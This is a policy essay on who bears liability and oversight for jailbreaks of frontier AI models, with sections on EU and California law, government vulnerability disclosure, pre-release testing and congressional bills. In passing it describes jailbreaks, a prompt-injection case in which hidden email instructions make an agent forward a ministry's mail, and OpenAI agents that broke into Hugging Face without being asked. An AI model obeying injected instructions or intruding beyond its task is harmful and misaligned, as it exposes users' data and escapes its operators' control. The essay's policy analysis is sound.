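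The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, including software and AI systems, even without proof that they were careless. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect results from a missing security update that it could have supplied. The provider of a hosted model controls it throughout its use, so the provider would find it difficult to blame the customer for an old version.

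But the directive helps few victims in these cases. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged private property or destroyed personal data. A patient hurt when a hospital's systems failed might qualify, but the hospital could not recover its own costs. The patient would also have to persuade a court that a jailbreakable model is defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, which might cover a business that sells stripped models. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

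SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Amazon finding and an ordinary breach at one hospital are both far below that threshold.

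The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI statute. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency's powers work best against false promises, such as a company advertising protections it doesn't have. They can also apply to deployers. After the Log4Shell flaw emerged, the FTC warned businesses that failing to patch it could break the law, and cited Equifax as an example.

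### Named roles and shared responsibility

Voluntary standards divide the work more explicitly than these laws do. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, assigns tasks to developers, "system operators" (roughly, deployers) and data custodians. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223.

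Developers have to supply security updates where possible and tell system operators about them, and system operators pass the updates on to users. A developer that can't supply an update needs another plan for reducing the risk. The insurer in the earlier example is a system operator, but if it retrained the model on its own claims, it would also become a developer. This division is clear and sensible, but because the standard requires updates only "where possible", it barely addresses open-weight models. It also doesn't specify how many jailbreaks a safeguard must stop.

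Cloud companies divide responsibility according to the service a customer buys. Amazon's "shared responsibility" model makes Amazon responsible for the security of its data centres and basic services, and customers responsible for what they build on them. In Microsoft's version for AI, the customer has the most responsibility when it runs a model itself and the least when it uses a finished product such as Copilot. Such a scheme can specify exactly which settings the insurer has to check, but its weakness is that the seller decides who is responsible for what.

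In the 2019 Capital One breach, an attacker got through a badly configured firewall that the bank ran on Amazon's cloud, obtained login credentials from an internal Amazon service, and took data on about 100 million Americans. Regulators fined the bank $80 million. Two senators argued that Amazon shared the blame because it had not adopted a protection against this kind of attack that its competitors already used. Amazon could make the bank's mistake harder for thousands of other customers to repeat, and in November 2019 it introduced a stronger version of the service.

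If an AI agent can send email without approval by default, many customers will leave that setting unchanged. A fair scheme would make the developer responsible for the default and the customer responsible for changing it.

### Whether developers should be liable

The case for making developers liable is strongest when the victim is an outsider. The hospital never agreed to Anthropic's terms and had no influence on its safeguards. If Anthropic narrows its safety margin, it gains customers who were tired of false alarms, while strangers bear the added risk. Liability would make the company count that risk as a cost and would leave the choice of precautions to the people who know most about them. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the factual premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how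 they test them.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which a victim wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. This is an advantage for AI, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer was. Weil would add punitive damages in cases that came close to disaster, because a company couldn't pay for an actual catastrophe.

The best objection to strict liability is that it could prevent releases that do more good than harm. Suppose a model brings defenders $100 million in benefits, earns its developer $10 million and causes $20 million in harm. Society gains $80 million on net, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it wouldn't release it. A developer might instead release the model but block more requests, which would hurt the programmers who already complain about Fable 5's filters. Vetted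 access weakens the objection, because the developer could still serve many defenders while giving fewer criminals access.

Another objection is that nobody has agreed on a standard of care. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that all models, like all software, will have vulnerabilities, and that patching them is ordinary engineering. If every useful model can be jailbroken, a successful jailbreak is weak evidence of negligence. In 2018 a US appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical-testing company, because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what LabMD had to do. An order to make a model reasonably resistant to jailbreaks could fail for the same reason.

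Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that the developer was negligent, but would still have to prove that its model caused the harm. The developer could argue that the criminal would have succeeded anyway with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and as open-weight models improve, this will often be true. The evidence would also be in the developer's logs, if it kept any.

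Liability could also entrench the largest companies. Anthropic can afford lawyers and large settlements because it raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A start-up can't afford them, and a developer that publishes weights for free has no revenue to pay for them. But exempting small developers altogether would let a company release a dangerous model without liability just because it had no assets to lose. Compulsory insurance for models above a capability threshold would be better, if insurers could estimate the risk well enough to sell it.

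On balance, the objections to making developers liable for every successful jailbreak are strong, but they have little force when the failure was avoidable. A developer would have little excuse for ignoring a credible report of a universal jailbreak, or for publishing weights without testing a copy with the safeguards removed. Courts could judge such failures without deciding what block rate a classifier should achieve. The same approach would make the insurer liable for letting its agent send email without restrictions.

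### What developers have taken on

Developers have accepted some of these duties voluntarily. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of their biological safeguards, though Anthropic's later programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid. Anthropic also doubled its cyber safeguards staff in the month before releasing Fable 5, and says it wants to find and fix major jailbreaks before criminals can use them. This comes close to accepting a duty to fix jailbreaks, but does not amount to accepting liability for the consequences if the company fails to do so.

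Anthropic's most expensive undertaking came in November. Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

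Besides the pause on releases, the same essay announced a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, until January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is using that time partly to improve the security of its weights, and has moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment projects. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

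The release pause deals with jailbreaks before anyone outside can use the model, when the developer has most control. It also undermines the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to hold back a model because its safeguards are weak. But it protects people only from Anthropic's future models, and Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough. The company has given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access", so people other than its managers may at least see the evidence.

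Amodei wants Congress to require some of these practices. Until it does, a developer can openly abandon a voluntary commitment at any time. If the developer breaks the commitment while still advertising it, the FTC could treat that as deception.

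## Government as finder, tester and regulator of model vulnerabilities

Only Anthropic can change Fable 5's weights and classifiers, so officials can't repair the model themselves. But they can discover jailbreaks, test models before release, or order companies to withdraw them. In June the US government ordered a withdrawal over a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, officials had described only verbally.

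### What an agency should tell a developer

When a US agency discovers a flaw in ordinary software that the vendor doesn't know about, it submits the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). A board of about ten departments and agencies then decides whether to disclose it by weighing the danger of leaving it open against its value for spying, policing and military operations. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, the board should disclose a flaw unless the government has an overriding reason for secrecy, and should review the flaws it keeps secret each year. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but the government did not publish how many it kept secret.

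The NSA runs the board's secretariat and has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. It reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for about five years and exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool. Microsoft published a patch in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to infect unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals.

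With AI models, the conflict depends on the kind of flaw. The NSA has little use for a jailbreak of Fable 5, since it has worked directly with a version of Mythos. A prompt injection could be much more valuable. If a foreign ministry let an AI agent read its email, hidden instructions in one message might make the agent forward the rest. An agency that discovered such a technique would be tempted to keep it secret, even though criminals could use it against American companies that run the same agent.

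The VEP would probably cover that prompt injection, because the charter defines a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A jailbreak fits this definition poorly, since the user gets a forbidden answer without exposing or damaging the provider's data. The charter also excludes some misuse of a product's available features, and an official could easily count "fix this code" as such misuse. The government appears to have published no equivalent process for jailbreaks. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, observed in May that precedent was setting the norms, including who gets advance notice.

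AISI set a good precedent when it reported its GPT-5.5 jailbreak to OpenAI, which then updated its safeguards. The June order set a worse one, if Anthropic's account is right. According to CEPA, the company says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. A verbal warning may justify an urgent phone call, but engineers need the prompts, the model's answers and the configuration the testers used. Even one written example would have helped, because researchers have trained classifiers against a jailbreak technique from a single example. Anthropic may already have had the details from Amazon, which would weaken its complaint. Still, a government that demands a fix should make sure the developer knows what to fix. If part of the evidence comes from an intelligence source, officials can share the prompt without revealing the source.

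### Testing before release

CAISI and AISI both test models before release, but neither can block a release. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily submitted models to CAISI since 2024, and many other leading developers later did the same.

The developer gives testers an early version of the model, ideally both with and without its safeguards. Testers can then measure how well the model attacks simulated networks without the safeguards, and how much work it takes to get past the safeguards and use that ability. They report weaknesses privately to the developer, which decides what to fix before launch.

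Both governments reviewed Fable 5 in this way, yet Amazon's researchers found their technique within two days of the launch. The official testers had looked hardest for universal jailbreaks, and no test can cover every way of phrasing a request, so the later finding doesn't mean they did poor work. But if officials may treat any such finding as grounds for withdrawal, a good test result gives the developer very little assurance.

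CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can also take a model off the market, so a developer that expects its test results to reach the department's export officials has a reason to hand over as little as possible. Britain's AISI is part of the science and technology department, which doesn't license exports.

The Commerce Department could have had more information. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that President Biden's 2023 order included a plan for the department to collect the results of developers' test attacks on their own models. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

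### The 30-day review

The June 2 executive order tried to make testing more regular while keeping it voluntary. Under the text in the Federal Register, if a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the classified benchmark, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

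Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners. Many press reports described it as a review before public release. The article also notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partner stage may last. If the developer agrees, a model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

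*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, an analysis by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues from the law firm Fenwick, says the order includes no penalty for developers that don't participate and no power to delay a release. The order also disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls this a stark contradiction.

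The disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every agency's existing powers, so the White House probably never made a legal promise that Commerce would leave released models alone. Anthropic couldn't have enforced such a promise in court anyway, because the order gives companies no enforceable rights.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks who has the final say if the testers don't finish within the 30 days or disagree with the developer about a remedy. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies can do the work, because CISA, one of the three responsible for setting up the process, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials.

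A review can also delay repairs. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a developer that has fixed a known flaw in its next model. A 30-day hold on that model leaves customers with the flaw for another month. A new classifier presumably wouldn't have to wait, because the developer can add it to the model already on sale. The process therefore gives developers a small incentive to add classifiers instead of training a safer model.

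### Who repairs the flaws that models find

The same order created a clearinghouse for the flaws that AI models find in other people's software. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley, calls it Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates scans so that companies don't all search the same program, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which patches are most urgent.

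The NSA's involvement raises the same conflict of interest as the VEP. A list of serious unpatched flaws would be as useful to American spies as to foreign ones, and the order does not forbid the NSA from using it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the things companies should consider before joining. A published rule that agencies may use these reports only for defence would probably persuade more companies to contribute.

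Coordination doesn't produce patches, though, and even cataloguing the flaws has become difficult. In April the standards agency NIST cut back its analysis of newly reported flaws because so many were arriving, according to Security Boulevard (2026).

Much of the repair work falls to volunteers. A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and publish a new version. Nick Wellnhofer is the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, which many commercial products use to read data files. In 2025 he was spending hours each week on security reports, and he announced that he would treat them like any other bug and no longer keep them secret while he worked on a fix.

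Paying for repairs would cost relatively little. Anthropic knew of no patch for 4,458 of the flaws it had disclosed by November 2. If each took six hours to check and fix, the backlog would take about 27,000 hours, or 15 people working for a year. At $100 an hour, that is $2.7 million. If each flaw took a full working week, the cost would be about $18 million, still far less than the $100 million in model credits that Anthropic offered to its partners. These time estimates are guesses, but they suggest that money isn't the main obstacle.

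The scarcer resource is people who know the code and whom the maintainer can trust. A contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, helped its overworked maintainer for about two years before hiding a backdoor in the tool, which was discovered in 2024. Maintainers can't safely accept every patch from a stranger or an AI model.

The executive order directs officials to look for grant money for detecting vulnerabilities with AI, but detection is already the fastest part of the job. Grants for repair would be more useful. A government could also expect any company that reports flaws in bulk to include a tested patch with each report and to pay someone the maintainer trusts to review it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act includes a modest version of this idea, requiring a manufacturer that fixes a flaw in someone else's component to share the fix with the maintainer.

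### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

After the June export order, it was unclear whether the government had singled out Anthropic or adopted a new policy for everyone. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared the model for broad release on July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

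Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) took the delay as evidence of a general policy. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion and added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already described the order against Anthropic as the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

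Strictly speaking, a licence is permission that the law requires, and no law required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just shut down a competitor's model, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an instruction. An informal request is also harder to contest than a licensing decision, because a company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge in court.

In October, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

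Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) confirms that the framework leaves out open models, so its delays fall unevenly. A closed American model may wait weeks for approval while users download an open one that has had no review. A researcher has already used Kimi K3, an open model, to discover new flaws in real software, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

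### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would establish the government's role in law. Hashim and colleagues write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to Capitol Releases. That version (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53, so the Amazon finding would fall far below this threshold too. Trahan has since revised the bill, which still sets no binding federal safety standards.

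The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

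| | June export order | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Officials' judgement of a security risk | A model the government considers dangerous | The planned release of an advanced model | A breach of government standards, or an unacceptable danger |
| Who tests | The order required no test | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
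| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Commerce Secretary |
| Speed | Offline within ninety minutes | Depends on the evaluations | Approval comes before release | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The bills' biggest improvement on the export order would be their use of evidence. In June the government acted on a competitor's report, and it has still not published a technical evaluation. Under the SAFE draft, an evaluator already inside Anthropic could have repeated Amazon's prompts the same day, tried them on harder code and compared the results with other models. Independent organisations could do this too, though probably more slowly, and regulators would have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient organisation.

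A statute would also be more open than a private letter. Even if the tests stayed secret, everyone could read who must submit a model and what officials may do with the result. The statute would treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike if both crossed the same threshold. No American statute could make Moonshot submit a model before publishing its weights in China, so equal treatment would extend only to companies the United States can regulate.

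Developers would probably also gain a better right of appeal. Courts can normally review an agency's final decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but export law exempts decisions like Lutnick's from that statute. Unless Congress wrote a similar exemption for the new regulator, a company whose model it blocked could ask a judge whether the evidence supported the decision. The SAFE sponsors promise due process in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) but do not describe an appeal.

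Their draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule plainly covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since nobody had asked them to. It's less clear whether it covers a criminal who jailbreaks Fable 5 to attack a hospital. The user intended that attack but the developer didn't, so the hospital's claim could depend on whose intention counts. States could still give victims stronger rights under any of the three bills.

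All three proposals lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. If the SAFE draft became law next spring, most of its measures would not apply until late 2028. Open-weight models have recently taken about five months to catch up on hacking, so they would probably pass Mythos 5 long before then.

### Discretion and a statutory process

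Officials need some discretion. If a public jailbreak let anyone use Fable 5 to break into power companies, a regulator that first had to hold a hearing would act too late. Publishing the evidence could spread the technique, and could expose a source if some of the evidence came from a spy or an intercepted message. Congress also can't predict which ability will matter next year, as shown by how quickly cyber tests have become outdated. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

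These arguments justify secrecy about attack techniques and sources, but not about the review procedure. Knowing how long a review takes or which official decides wouldn't help a developer break into anything. When Trump signed the June order, a critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance and have a right to know how the system works. Unpublished rules also make favouritism hard for outsiders to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other, though nobody has evidence of anything like this.

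The case for a statute rests partly on distrust of the companies. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary, and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

A statute can still be badly designed. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October, could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. The James Madison Institute warns of the opposite danger, that whichever administration inherits a regulatory choke point will use it as a political tool. This is a serious objection to the MONITOR Act, which would require approval for every advanced model, but it applies more strongly to the present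 system, which has the same choke point and fewer limits on its use.

An emergency power with an expiry date would meet much of the need for speed. American courts already set such a limit on temporary restraining orders granted without hearing the other side, which normally expire after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend them. Judges also examine classified evidence in private when they approve intelligence surveillance, so secret evidence need not prevent review. Under a 14-day limit, the order against Anthropic would have expired on June 26 unless officials had shown a judge why Fable 5 should stay offline. The model was still offline for everyone on that date.
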